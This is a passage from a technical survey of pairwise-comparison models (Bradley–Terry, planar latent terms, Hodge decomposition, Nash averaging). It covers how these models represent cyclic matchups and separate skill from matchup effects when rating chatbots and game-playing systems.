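If the analyst turns off the within-dyad correlation, the likelihood counts every game twice and the standard errors shrink by a factor of √2. Suppose A beats B in 59 games out of 100. The win logit is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.20, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Counting each game twice turns this into 118 wins in 200, which lowers the standard error to 0.14 and makes the result significant.

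Leaving the correlation on helps only partly. As the estimate of ρ approaches −1, the second copy of each game correctly adds less and less information, but the fitting method in Hoff's preprint rescales the data using 1/√(1 + ρ), which is infinite at −1, the one value that wins and losses require. The option for symmetric networks doesn't work either, because it assumes y_ij = y_ji. Blanking out the lower half of the table removes the duplicates, but it leaves a_i and b_i as separate effects and brings back an intercept that depends on the order in which the analyst listed the systems. The model for wins needs a likelihood that includes each game once, with +a_i for one system and −a_j for the other.

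### A check that can detect matchup structure

Hoff's triadic sum also fails for win data, because if the residuals are skew-symmetric, the sum is zero whatever the results were. Each triple of systems can be traversed in two directions, which contribute ε_ij ε_jk ε_ki and ε_ik ε_kj ε_ji. Skew-symmetry means that each of the three factors in the second product is minus a factor in the first, so the second product is minus the first and the two cancel.

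In the earlier 75 per cent cycle, the product of the three win logits is 1.33 in one direction and −1.33 in the other, so they sum to zero. The simulated sums are also zero, so an analyst would conclude that Bradley–Terry fits, even though it misses the cycle entirely. The triadic statistic in the 2021 paper, Σ ε_ij ε_ik ε_jk, fails in the same way because exchanging j and k reverses its sign.

Adding around the triangle instead of multiplying gives the curl, and squaring it removes the dependence on direction. The replacement is therefore

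Σ (m_ij + m_jk + m_ki)²,

with each triple counted once. Ratings cancel out of every curl, so the analyst can use the win logits directly and has no need to fit ratings first.

Hoff's comparison still works with the new statistic, and is needed because sampling error makes squared curls positive even when the true results are additive. The squared curl is 3.67 for the systems in the running example, but it would average only about 0.15 in tables simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The additive model therefore clearly fails, even though the observed results contain no cycle.

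The sum uses only triangles, so it misses longer loops when some pairs have never met. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) therefore defines the curl for loops of any length. Its example is a ring of four competitors, each of whom beats the next 99 per cent of the time.

### How much of the variation comes from matchups

Random effects give a simple measure of how much the planar term matters. Suppose the additive effects a_i have variance σ², and the coordinates u_i and v_i have mean zero and variance τ², with all of them independent. The difference a_i − a_j then has variance 2σ². Each of the products u_i v_j and v_i u_j has variance τ² × τ² = τ⁴, and the two are uncorrelated, so the planar term has variance 2τ⁴. The matchup share of the variance in win logits is therefore

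τ⁴ / (σ² + τ⁴).

The fourth power makes this share very sensitive to τ. In the table below, σ is half a logit, so the gap in additive effects between two randomly chosen systems has a standard deviation of 123 Elo points.

| τ | Standard deviation of the planar term, in Elo points | Matchup share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 61 | 20% |
| 0.71 | 123 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 246 | 80% |

Doubling the coordinates from 0.25 to 0.50 raises the planar term's share of the variance from negligible to a fifth. If a model has several independent planar terms of the same size, their variances add.

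Under these assumptions, the average squared curl is 6τ⁴ plus a contribution from sampling error, so an analyst can get a rough value of τ from the win table before fitting a model. The covariances of the social relations model give another way to estimate the split between additive and matchup effects. One system's win logits against two different opponents have covariance σ², all of it from the shared additive effect. Their correlation is half of one minus the matchup share, so it is 0.5 if Bradley–Terry holds and 0 if all the variation comes from matchups. Strang and colleagues prove a more general version for competitors whose traits are independent draws from one distribution. They show that the expected size of the cyclic part depends only on the variance of the win logits, this correlation, the number of competitors, and the number of pairs that can meet.

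In a small pool, ratings absorb much of the matchup effects. If a system has only two opponents and happens to match up well against both, it will have a good record, and its rating will count that as skill. When every pair's win logit is known and the ratings are fitted by least squares, they absorb on average a fraction 2/N of the matchup variance among N systems, which is two thirds in a pool of three, a quarter in a pool of eight, and 2 per cent in a pool of 100.

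## Can a rank-one term represent a cycle?

A rank-one term cannot represent a cycle, because a rank-one term for wins and losses has to be zero. The lowest-rank nonzero term is the planar term u_i v_j − v_i u_j, which has rank two and can represent a cycle. It is easy to mistake for a rank-one term because it corresponds to r = 1 in Hoff's model and gives each system one pair of latent numbers. The planar term can also describe results with no cycle, so a fitted multiplicative term is not proof that any systems beat each other in a circle.

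### Why the rank is always even

In a rank-one matrix every entry is a product x_i y_j, with one number for the row and one for the column. If such a matrix is also skew-symmetric, its diagonal entries are zero, so x_i y_i = 0 for every i. If some x_i is not zero, y_i must be zero. Skew-symmetry then gives x_i y_j = −x_j y_i = 0 for every j, so every y_j is zero and the matrix is zero.

A table of win logits is skew-symmetric, so its rank cannot be one or any other odd number. Balduzzi and colleagues use the standard fact that the non-zero eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary and come in pairs, iλ and −iλ, so there is always an even number of them.

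Bradley–Terry ratings, the special case with every v_i equal to 1, also produce a table of rank two, so we cannot tell a perfect ranking from a perfect cycle by the table's rank.

Any table for three systems has rank at most 2, so some planar term matches it exactly. A good fit in a pool of three is therefore no evidence for the model. In larger pools, a planar term can't match every table. For 100 systems it has 197 free parameters, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry and 4,950 for an unrestricted table.

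### Three points 120 degrees apart

Treat (u_i, v_i) as a point in a plane, at distance ρ_i from the origin and at angle θ_i, measured anticlockwise. Then u_i = ρ_i cos θ_i and v_i = ρ_i sin θ_i, and the planar term becomes

u_i v_j − v_i u_j = ρ_i ρ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i).

System i is the favourite whenever j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. If the points' distances from the origin are fixed, the advantage is largest at a quarter turn and zero when the points lie in the same direction or in opposite directions.

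A cycle needs points that surround the origin. For example, A, B and C could lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each 1.126 units from the origin.

| | u | v | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.126 | 0 | B |
| **B** | −0.563 | 0.975 | C |
| **C** | −0.563 | −0.975 | A |

A's win logit against B is 1.126 × 0.975 − 0 × (−0.563) = 1.10, which gives a win rate of 75 per cent. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. This is the 75 per cent cycle that Bradley–Terry could fit only as three even matches.

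If C moves to the opposite side of the origin, at 60 degrees, both of its coordinates change sign, which reverses all its results. A then beats C, C beats B, and A still beats B, each 75 per cent of the time. The cycle has become the ranking A, C, B, although the planar term has the same form and the points are as far from the origin as before.

### When a planar term contains a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues generalize this picture using the convex hull of the points, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. If the origin lies inside the hull, the planar term is fully cyclic, meaning that a single cycle runs through every system, and if the origin lies outside, the term is transitive. These are the only two possibilities, apart from borderline cases with exactly even matches.

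This follows from the angular gaps between neighbouring points, going anticlockwise around the origin. When the origin is inside the hull, every gap is less than half a turn, so each system beats the next and the last beats the first. When the origin is outside, one gap is more than half a turn. In anticlockwise order from the end of that gap, each system beats all later ones, which gives a ranking.

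In the transitive case, Bertrand and colleagues show that one can rotate the plane until every v_i is positive. Writing s_i for u_i / v_i, the planar term becomes

m_ij = v_i v_j (s_i − s_j).

They call s_i the system's strength and v_i its consistency. Strength alone determines the favourite. A system with high consistency beats weaker opponents by a wide margin and loses heavily to stronger ones, while a system with low consistency plays close matches against everyone. Bradley–Terry assumes that all systems are equally consistent.

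This form fits the running example exactly, which no set of ratings could do. One solution gives A, B and C strengths of 2.20, 0.63 and 0, with consistencies of 1, 0.13 and 1. B's low consistency keeps both of its matches close to even, so A can have a large advantage over C even though A has only a small advantage over B, and B over C. The planar term is far from zero in this example, even though the results contain no cycle.

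It also fits the three-player game in which Bradley–Terry ranked player 2 above player 1. With strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21, it reproduces all three win rates and ranks player 1 first.

A term can be "fully cyclic" even when most triples of systems are not cycles. Suppose N points lie in independent random directions from the origin. The term gives a ranking when all the points fit on one side of a line through the origin, which happens exactly when one point has all the others within half a turn anticlockwise. Each point has a 1 in 2^(N−1) chance of being that point, and only one can be, so the chance of a ranking is N/2^(N−1). With ten systems, that chance is 2 per cent, and the term is fully cyclic the other 98 per cent of the time. On average, a quarter of the triples are cycles, the same share as if coin flips had decided every matchup.

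Once the model includes ratings, checking the hull condition on the planar term is not enough to tell whether the results contain a cycle. If A in the 75 per cent cycle is rated 1.2 logits above B and C, C's win logit against A falls from 1.10 to −0.10, so A beats both others and the cycle disappears. The planar term hasn't changed, so the origin is still inside the hull. An analyst looking for cycles therefore has to check the complete win logits.

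### More than one plane

Four systems have six win logits, and a single planar term can match them only if

m_12 m_34 − m_13 m_24 + m_14 m_23 = 0.

Most tables fail this condition and need a second planar term, which gives each system another pair of numbers. Any table for N systems is the sum of at most N/2 planar terms, each in its own plane. One can choose these terms so that the lists of coordinates in different planes are perpendicular, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero.

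Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of the terms in this decomposition is transitive. The consistencies in a transitive term are all positive. If two terms were transitive, the products of their consistencies would also be positive and could not add up to zero.

A table with two planar terms need not contain a cycle. Suppose four systems have a strict order, and each beats every system below it 75 per cent of the time. All six win logits are 1.10, and the condition above fails because its left side is 1.10². The table therefore splits into two planar terms, whose values depend only on how far apart two systems are in the ranking.

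| Places apart | Larger planar term | Smaller planar term | Win logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.23 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 |

The larger term is a ranking. In the smaller term, the first system beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This cycle exists only in the decomposition. It corrects the larger term, which makes matches between systems two places apart too lopsided and the other matches too close.

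### A cycle and a system that beats all its members

Suppose a new chatbot, D, beats three older ones that form a cycle. This is ordinary when newer models are much stronger, but a single planar term cannot describe it. Every opponent D beats lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from D, so all of them lie on one side of a line through the origin. The origin is therefore outside their convex hull, so they cannot form a cycle.

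When the three points are 120 degrees apart, their u's sum to zero and so do their v's. D's win logits against A, B and C therefore also sum to zero, wherever D is placed. If D beats A and B 90 per cent of the time each, both win logits are 2.20, so the model must predict a logit of −4.39 against C, which is a win rate of about 1 per cent.

*A Theory of Tournament Representations* (2021) proves more generally that a rank-two table can produce a given pattern of who usually beats whom exactly when, for every system, there is no cycle among the opponents it beats and none among the opponents that beat it. Every such pattern can be made by starting with a ranking, choosing a group of systems, and reversing every result between that group and the rest, as moving C across the origin did.

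Adding a rating a_i solves the problem. If D has a rating of 2.20 and the others have a rating of zero, D can sit at the origin of the plane, where its planar term is zero against everyone. D then beats A, B and C 90 per cent of the time, while they continue to beat each other in a cycle. The model now has three numbers per system, and its table of win logits has rank four.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching theorem for models that use planes and no ratings. Such a model can represent a cycle together with a system that beats all its members if and only if it has at least two planes. The construction puts the cycle in one plane, with the dominant system at the origin. In the other plane, all members of the cycle share one point, and the dominant system lies a quarter turn clockwise from it. This second plane replaces a rating but uses two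 numbers per system instead of one.

The theorem also states that, for any number of planes, there is some cycle to which the model cannot add a dominant system. Huang and colleagues prove this only for the case where the cycle forms the same circle of points in every plane and those points stay fixed when the dominant system is added. A model with two or more planes could instead put the whole cycle in one plane and use another for the dominant system.

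A different example does support the claim if the model has to match the win logits exactly. Five systems form a ring, and each beats the next two 75 per cent of the time. Their table of win logits has rank four, so it uses both planes of a two-plane model. Each system's win logits sum to zero, so in any exact fit the five points sum to zero in each plane. A sixth system's win logits against the five must therefore also sum to zero, which means it cannot beat them all. In the same way, a ring of 2k + 1 systems, each beating the next k, uses all k planes of a k-plane model. If the model only had to predict the right winners, one plane would be enough for the ring.

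Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model avoids this difficulty by adding a separate rating. The model limits the size of the multiplicative part, so a large enough lead in rating always outweighs it. Their trained version also clips ratings to a fixed range, so this guarantee holds only if the range is wide enough. In their test on synthetic preferences with a cycle and a dominant answer, a model with one plane and no rating failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts.

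### A family of related models

Several research groups have proposed almost the same formula under different names. The blade-chest model, proposed by Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims in 2016, gives each player a list of attacking numbers b_i, the blade, and a list of defending numbers c_i, the chest. In the "inner" version, the matchup part is b_i·c_j − c_i·b_j, a sum of one planar term for each position in the lists. The "distance" version uses squared distances instead, so i gains when its blade is close to j's chest and its chest is far from j's blade.

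Descriptions of this model differ on whether it includes a rating. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, include one in both versions, while *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) leaves it out of both. For the inner version this matters a great deal, since without a rating a single pair of numbers cannot hold a cycle and a dominant system. The distance version has a rating built in. Expanding the squares gives

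‖b_j − c_i‖² − ‖b_i − c_j‖² = 2(b_i·c_j − c_i·b_j) + (‖c_i‖² − ‖b_i‖²) − (‖c_j‖² − ‖b_j‖²),

which is twice the inner version plus a difference between two numbers, one for each player. With one blade number and one chest number per player, this is already enough to hold a cycle and a player that beats all its members.

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced multidimensional Elo, a rating plus k planar terms, for game-playing programs. With k = 1, it has the same formula as the planar model with ratings in the previous section. They also require the latent coordinates to be perpendicular to the ratings and to sum to zero, which affects how the model divides results between skill and matchups.

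*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to individual answers instead of whole systems. Its General Preference Model, used to train chatbots, predicts which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer. A language model reads the prompt and an answer and produces the answer's 2k latent numbers, and the prompt also sets a scale for each plane. The model has no separate rating, but one plane can hold an answer's rating if the plane's other coordinate is constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula can match any table of preferences if k is large enough. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a separate rating to this design.

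The intransitive clustered Bradley–Terry model, from *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, is one of the other two models, neither of which fixes a small number of planes. It adds a number θ_ij for each pair, but allows only K distinct non-zero sizes across the whole table. It also groups the ratings into a limited number of skill levels. The 75 per cent cycle then needs one skill level and one size of θ, 1.10. The drawback is that θ must be chosen separately for each pair, and a pair with no games has no results from which to choose it. A planar term can predict such a matchup from the two systems' results against others.

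Lee and Chen restrict the total size of the table's planar terms instead of their number. They limit the nuclear norm of the win logits, which is twice the sum of the λ's from the eigenvalue pairs. This allows a few strong patterns along with many weak ones, which they consider more realistic than an exact low rank. Differences in average skill also count toward this limit.

In the table below, P_ij is a sum of k planar terms, and the last column shows whether the model can represent a cycle and a system that beats every member of that cycle.

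| Model | Win logit m_ij | Restriction | Cycle and dominant system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade-chest, inner | r_i − r_j + b_i·c_j − c_i·b_j | Lists of length d | Yes; without ratings, only if d ≥ 2 |
| Blade-chest, distance | r_i − r_j + ‖b_j − c_i‖² − ‖b_i − c_j‖² | Lists of length d | Yes |
| Multidimensional Elo | r_i − r_j + P_ij | Coordinates perpendicular to ratings | Yes |
| Intransitive clustered Bradley–Terry | r_i − r_j + θ_ij | Few distinct values of r and θ | Yes |
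| General Preference Model | P_ij, with each plane scaled by the prompt | k planes | Only if k ≥ 2 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | r_i − r_j + P_ij, with each plane scaled by the prompt | Latent vector of length 1 | Yes, if the range of ratings is wide enough |
| Approximately low-rank model | m_ij, any skew-symmetric table | Nuclear norm at most C × N | Yes, if the limit is loose enough |

All seven can represent a cycle, and all can also represent results without one.

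### Correlated performances

Some models use latent factors for a different purpose. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, suppose that a chatbot's performance varies from one comparison to the next around a mean score μ_i, and that the performances of different chatbots can be correlated. Leaving ties aside, the win logit is

m_ij = (μ_i − μ_j) / √s_ij,

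where s_ij is the variance of the difference between the two performances. The latent factors enter through this variance, which is

s_ij = d_i + d_j + ‖λ_i − λ_j‖².

Here d_i is the part of chatbot i's variation that it shares with no other chatbot, and λ_i is a list of numbers describing how it depends on the shared factors. Two chatbots with similar lists tend to do well and badly together, so the difference between their scores varies less. The same gap in mean scores then produces a more lopsided record.

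The square root is always positive, so the chatbot with the higher mean is always the favourite. The factors can change the size of an advantage but not its direction, so the model cannot produce a cycle, however many factors it has. A model of paired comparisons can use factors to represent cycles only if they enter through a term that can reverse the favourite.

Correlated performances can still explain some results that Bradley–Terry cannot. In the running example, suppose A's mean is 0.20 above B's and B's is 0.08 above C's. If the difference between A and C has a standard deviation of 0.13, and the other two differences have standard deviations of 1, the model reproduces all three win rates. A beats C 90 per cent of the time because their performances rise and fall almost together, so A's small lead in mean performance is enough to win most of their comparisons.

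However, the model cannot match some tables that contain no cycle. One example is the earlier game in which player 1 wins 55 per cent of the time against both opponents and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent of games. If g is the gap in mean score between players 2 and 3, player 1 can have the same win rate against both only if the standard deviation of its difference from player 3 exceeds that of its difference from player 2 by about 5g. But the 95 per cent win rate requires the difference between players 2 and 3 to have a standard deviation of only 0.34g. Standard deviations of differences obey the triangle inequality, so the first two can differ by at most the third, and the model cannot meet both requirements. A planar term matches this game exactly.

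The absence of cycles also depends on the shape of the variation in performance. Ameli and colleagues assume that the difference between two performances is symmetric around the difference in means, so the system with the higher mean wins more than half the time. Makhijani and Ugander show that cycles can occur with other shapes, using a set of four dice known as Efron's dice.

| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats, two times in three |
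|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | B |
| **B** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | C |
| **C** | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | D |
| **D** | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | A |

The rolls are independent and each die has a single mean, yet the four dice form a cycle. Die A beats die B despite having a lower mean, because A usually wins by one point and occasionally loses by three.

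## How is average skill separated from matchup structure?

The usual method averages each system's win logits over the pool and treats that average as the system's additive effect. The matchup component is whatever the averages don't explain. Statisticians call this split the Hodge decomposition. It is unique for any complete table of results, but it depends on which other systems are in the pool, and other definitions of skill can split the same table differently.

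### Averaging the win logits

For N systems, with m_ii = 0, set

a_i = (1/N) Σ_j m_ij and c_ij = m_ij − (a_i − a_j).

The additive effects a_i sum to zero, because every m_ij cancels against m_ji. Summing c_ij over all opponents j then gives N a_i − N a_i = 0, so every row of the matchup component sums to zero. A system's good matchups therefore exactly offset its bad ones, leaving no average skill in c. This is the only split with this property, because if the rows of c and the ratings both sum to zero, averaging row i of the win logits returns a_i.

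The matchup component is also an average of curls. Balduzzi and colleagues write it as

c_ij = (1/N) Σ_k (m_ij + m_jk + m_ki),

which measures how far i's result against j departs from what their results against every third system would suggest.

Suppose A, B and C have skills of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 logits, and a cycle of strength g adds g to the win logits of A over B, B over C and C over A. With g = 1, the win logits are 1.4 for A over B, 1.4 for B over C, and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for A over C. An analyst can recover the skills and g from these three numbers alone. Each system's skill is its average win logit, counting 0 against itself, which gives (0 + 1.4 − 0.2)/3 = 0.4 for A, (−1.4 + 0 + 1.4)/3 = 0 for B, and (0.2 − 1.4 + 0)/3 = −0.4 for C. The curl, which is the sum of the win logits around the cycle, is 1.4 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 3, and dividing it by 3 gives g = 1.

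Multiplying each additive difference a_i − a_j by the matching c_ij and summing over all pairs gives zero. The sum of squared win logits therefore equals the additive part's sum of squares plus the matchup component's. Okahara and colleagues use this to report each part's share of the total. At g = 1, the sums of squares are 0.96 for the additive part and 3 for the matchup component, so matchups account for 76 per cent of the total.

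| g | A over B | B over C | A over C | Curl | Matchup share | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | no |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11% | no |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 44% | no |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 67% | no, but A and C are even |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 76% | yes |

A cycle appears only when g exceeds 0.8, because until then A's lead in skill over C outweighs C's advantage in the matchup. Okahara and colleagues give the general rule that if i beats j and j beats k, the three form a cycle when their curl is larger than m_ij + m_jk, which here means 3g > 0.8 + 2g. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once the curl is larger than the smaller of those two logits, which here means g > 0.2. If the matchup effects ran the other way, so that B gained against A, C against B and A against C, a cycle would appear once g exceeded 0.4.

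So matchups can make up nearly two thirds of the variation in a table even when its results rank all the systems consistently. Many authors call the matchup component "cyclic", and taken alone it does contain a cycle. Each of its rows sums to zero, so every system that loses a matchup in it also wins one, and following the wins from system to system eventually leads back to a system already visited. But as with the planar term, that cycle need not appear in the results.

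If a model includes a trait of each system, such as its average answer length, as a difference x_i − x_j, the trait can explain only the additive part of the results, because the difference has zero curl. Okahara and colleagues therefore add variables measured on the pair, which can explain both parts.

### Why Bradley–Terry gives slightly different numbers

On a balanced schedule with g = 1, Bradley–Terry gives A, B and C ratings of about 0.35, 0 and −0.35. The order is right but the gaps are too small. The model matches each system's total wins, and the logistic curve flattens at high logits, so A's advantage of 1.4 over B raises its rating less than it would if ratings were plain averages of logits.

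The two methods can also rank systems differently. Suppose X beats Z 99 per cent of the time, Y beats Z 90 per cent of the time, and Y beats X 60 per cent of the time. Y wins more games, so Bradley–Terry ranks Y first. But X has the higher average logit, 1.40 against 0.87, because going from 90 to 99 per cent more than doubles the logit. Okahara and colleagues note that, for win-loss data, even a complete and balanced schedule doesn't guarantee that Bradley–Terry recovers the additive part.

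Averaging logits also has a weakness, since much of X's lead depends on distinguishing a 99 per cent win rate from a 90 per cent one. A system that has won every game against some opponent has an infinite average. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) avoids this by applying the least-squares form of the Hodge method to differences in win rate instead of logits. On a balanced schedule, that version ranks systems by total wins, as Bradley–Terry does.

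If some pairs have never met, simple row averages no longer work. Jiang and colleagues instead choose the ratings that minimise the squared errors over the observed pairs. The remainder has two parts, one made of curls around triangles and a "harmonic" part for the longer loops that triangles miss. As a rough guide, they suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful but the order of distant ones is sound. For example, gourmets may disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, yet nearly all of them put caviar and truffles above all three.

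### A ranking hidden in the planar term

A model with ratings and a planar term doesn't make this split automatically. Write ū and v̄ for the averages of the latent coordinates over the pool. The planar term's own row average is

(1/N) Σ_j (u_i v_j − v_i u_j) = v̄ u_i − ū v_i = h_i.

If the points are centred on the origin, ū, v̄ and every h_i are zero. Otherwise the planar term contains a ranking with ratings h_i, in addition to the ratings the model reports. In the three-system example at g = 1, this makes the reported ratings badly misleading.

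| Reported ratings of A, B, C | Latent points (u, v) of A, B, C | Hidden ratings h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, −0.4 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0.4), (0, 1.4), (−1, −0.6) | 0.4, 0, −0.4 |
| −0.4, 0, 0.4 | (1, 0.8), (0, 1.8), (−1, −0.2) | 0.8, 0, −0.8 |

All three rows give identical win logits, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. The ratings alone would suggest that A is best in the first row, that the systems are equally skilled in the second, and that C is best in the third.

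The remedy is to subtract ū and v̄ from the coordinates after fitting and add h_i to the rating of system i. The predictions stay the same, and the ratings become the additive effects of the Hodge decomposition. A model with several planes needs this correction in each plane. When every v_i is 1, the model is equivalent to Bradley–Terry, and centring sets every v_i to zero and moves the entire planar term into the ratings.

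Multidimensional Elo includes this correction by requiring its coordinates to sum to zero. It also requires them to be perpendicular to the ratings, which isn't needed for the separation and rules out some tables. With three systems, lists that sum to zero have only two independent directions. Unequal ratings occupy one, leaving only one for a planar term, which needs two. Taken literally, the perpendicularity condition therefore excludes the example above.

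The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which scores answers with a rating plus planar terms, has no such step. Huang and colleagues prove that its two parts match the transitive and cyclic components if the latent vectors average to zero. They fix each vector's length at one and assume that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. In a trained version with one plane, they found a mean of about (0.13, −0.51), which is 0.53 from the origin. An even spread would put this distance at zero, and a single shared direction would put it at one. Before the model scales for the prompt, a mean of that size can hide a rating difference of up to 1.05 between two answers, while the planar term never exceeds 1.

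Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may carry some transitive signal, but point out that the model still predicts preferences better than its rivals. This leakage doesn't prevent good predictions, but it matters when someone uses the parts separately, as their own training method does. The first round of that method doubles the weight on the ratings and gives the cyclic part no weight, so it leaves out any ranking information the cyclic part contains. A single mean is also a coarse check for leakage, because the model only compares answers to the same prompt, so the vectors would have to be centred separately for each prompt.

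### Adding a copy of a system

The additive effect is an average over the pool, so it changes when the pool does. In a pure cycle of strength 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 73 per cent of the time, and all three additive effects are zero. If an exact copy of B is added, A beats two opponents and loses to one, so its additive effect becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.25. C's becomes −0.25, and B and its copy are both at zero.

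A now leads C by half a logit, or 87 Elo points, although C still beats A as often as before. To offset that lead, C's matchup advantage over A grows from 1 to 1.5 logits. With ten copies of B in the pool, A's lead over C would be 1.5 logits. Unlike the schedule effects described earlier, this distortion remains even when every pair plays equally often.

Near-copies are common in practice, such as the AlphaGo variants in Balduzzi and colleagues' Go data. Vadori and Savani tested how a copy affects Elo ratings in a four-player game (*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, 2023). They added a copy of the weakest player, which player 3 beats easily. On a scale from 0 for the worst player to 1 for the best, player 3's rating rose from 0.56 to 0.66.

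One could give each copy of B half the weight of each other system. Any weights q_j that sum to one define a valid split, with a_i = Σ_j q_j m_ij and a matchup component in which the weighted sum of each row is zero. "Average skill" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses the weights. Equal weights are a convention, and a poor one when the pool contains many near-duplicates, but choosing other weights by hand requires deciding which systems count as copies.

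### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, derives the weights from the results. It uses a game in which two players each choose a mix of systems. A player's payoff is the average win logit of a system drawn from their mix against one drawn from the other player's. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix, so no system has a positive average logit against the equilibrium mix. That average is the system's Nash rating. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one, as measured by entropy.

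In the pure cycle, the equilibrium mix is one third of each system. Adding the copy of B splits B's third into one sixth for each version, leaves A and C at one third each, and keeps every rating at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies never affect the ratings.

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, trace the idea to voting theory, where it is called maximal lotteries. They argue that an equal-weight average treats every opponent as equally likely, when a real opponent would favour its strongest options. This argument is good for games like Go or poker but weaker for chatbots, because people don't choose a chatbot to defeat another one.

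The three-system example shows the method's drawbacks. At g = 0.7, A beats both others, so the equilibrium mix is A alone. The Nash ratings are 0 for A, −1.1 for B and −0.1 for C. C ranks well above B, even though B beats C 75 per cent of the time, because only results against A count. At g = 1, the three systems form a cycle and all the ratings are zero, so the ratings don't show A's higher average skill.

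The Nash ratings jump between these cases. As g rises from 0.79 to 0.81, A's win rate against C falls from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent, and B's Nash rating rises from −1.19 to 0, or by about 207 Elo points. It would take roughly 160,000 games between A and C to establish which of them is favoured. The additive effects don't change over this range. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same kind of jump, and concede that Nash averaging, which they call "a harsh master", takes control away from the user.

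*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related equilibrium method on language models, treating prompts as players too. Before any prompts were added, its ranking differed from Elo's by only a place or two for a few models. Adding redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model lowered that model's Elo ranking but left the equilibrium ranking unchanged, and adding near-copies of prompts had a limited effect on the equilibrium ranking. However, picking the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer guaranteed this protection, so Balduzzi and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over to games with more than two players. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a different rating for such games that copies cannot affect.

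Analysts who need only a ranking can use a simpler method, the voting rule Ranked Pairs. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), its winner stays the same when clones join the pool.

### Rival definitions of the transitive part

The Hodge decomposition defines skill as an average, so it can rank two systems in the opposite order from the results of their matches against each other. This happens in the earlier game where Bradley–Terry put player 2 ahead of player 1, although player 1 usually wins their matches. The additive effects are 0.13 for player 1 and 0.91 for player 2, which widens player 2's lead from 77 Elo points to 136.

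Bertrand and colleagues therefore drop the ratings, split the whole table of win logits into planar terms, or "discs", and rank players by their strength scores in the largest disc if that disc is transitive. This puts player 1 first, but it also changes what counts as skill. In the three-system example at g = 0.7, a single transitive disc fits the table perfectly, so none of the variation is cyclic by this definition, whereas the Hodge decomposition assigns 60 per cent of it to matchups. Published figures for non-transitivity are therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

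Discs can also fail to recover a ranking. Vadori and Savani constructed a four-player game with a strict order, in which each player usually beats everyone below. Player 2 loses to player 1 in 94 per cent of games and beats players 3 and 4 only 53 per cent of the time, while player 3 beats player 4 in 81 per cent. Elo, the row averages and the transitive disc all wrongly rank player 3 above player 2. Another of their games has five players in a strict order, but when they split its win-rate differences into discs, both discs were cyclic. They say such cases are rare, but an analyst who found no transitive disc in that game would wrongly conclude that the players had no ranking.

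Their alternative, an ordinal potential, depends only on who usually beats whom. It gives each player a number Φ_i such that i never has a lower number than a player it usually beats. They prove that such numbers exist for any strict order and reproduce it exactly. One way to find them is to compress all the winning margins until they are nearly equal and then fit Elo ratings. A player's rating then reflects how many opponents it beats and depends very little on the margins. In the four-player game, this puts players 2 and 3 in the right order but distorts the margins. Converted back to win rates, the ratings imply that player 1 beats player 2 in 57 per cent of games instead of 94.

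All players in a cycle must have the same value of Φ, because Φ can never rise from one player to the next around the cycle and must return to its starting value. The table compares the definitions on the three-system example.

| Method | g = 0.7, no cycle | g = 1, a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Additive part (Hodge) | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.4, 0, −0.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, balanced schedule | 0.38, 0, −0.38 | 0.35, 0, −0.35 |
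| Nash averaging | 0, −1.1, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Disc decomposition | A, then B, then C | one cyclic disc, no ranking |
| Ordinal potential | A, then B, then C | all equal |

Giving all the players in a cycle the same rating works well when cycles are small or confined to one level of skill. Vadori and Savani studied 20 players from AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, and found that the top seven each had their own rating, the next 12 formed a cycle and shared a rating, and the last player lost to everyone.

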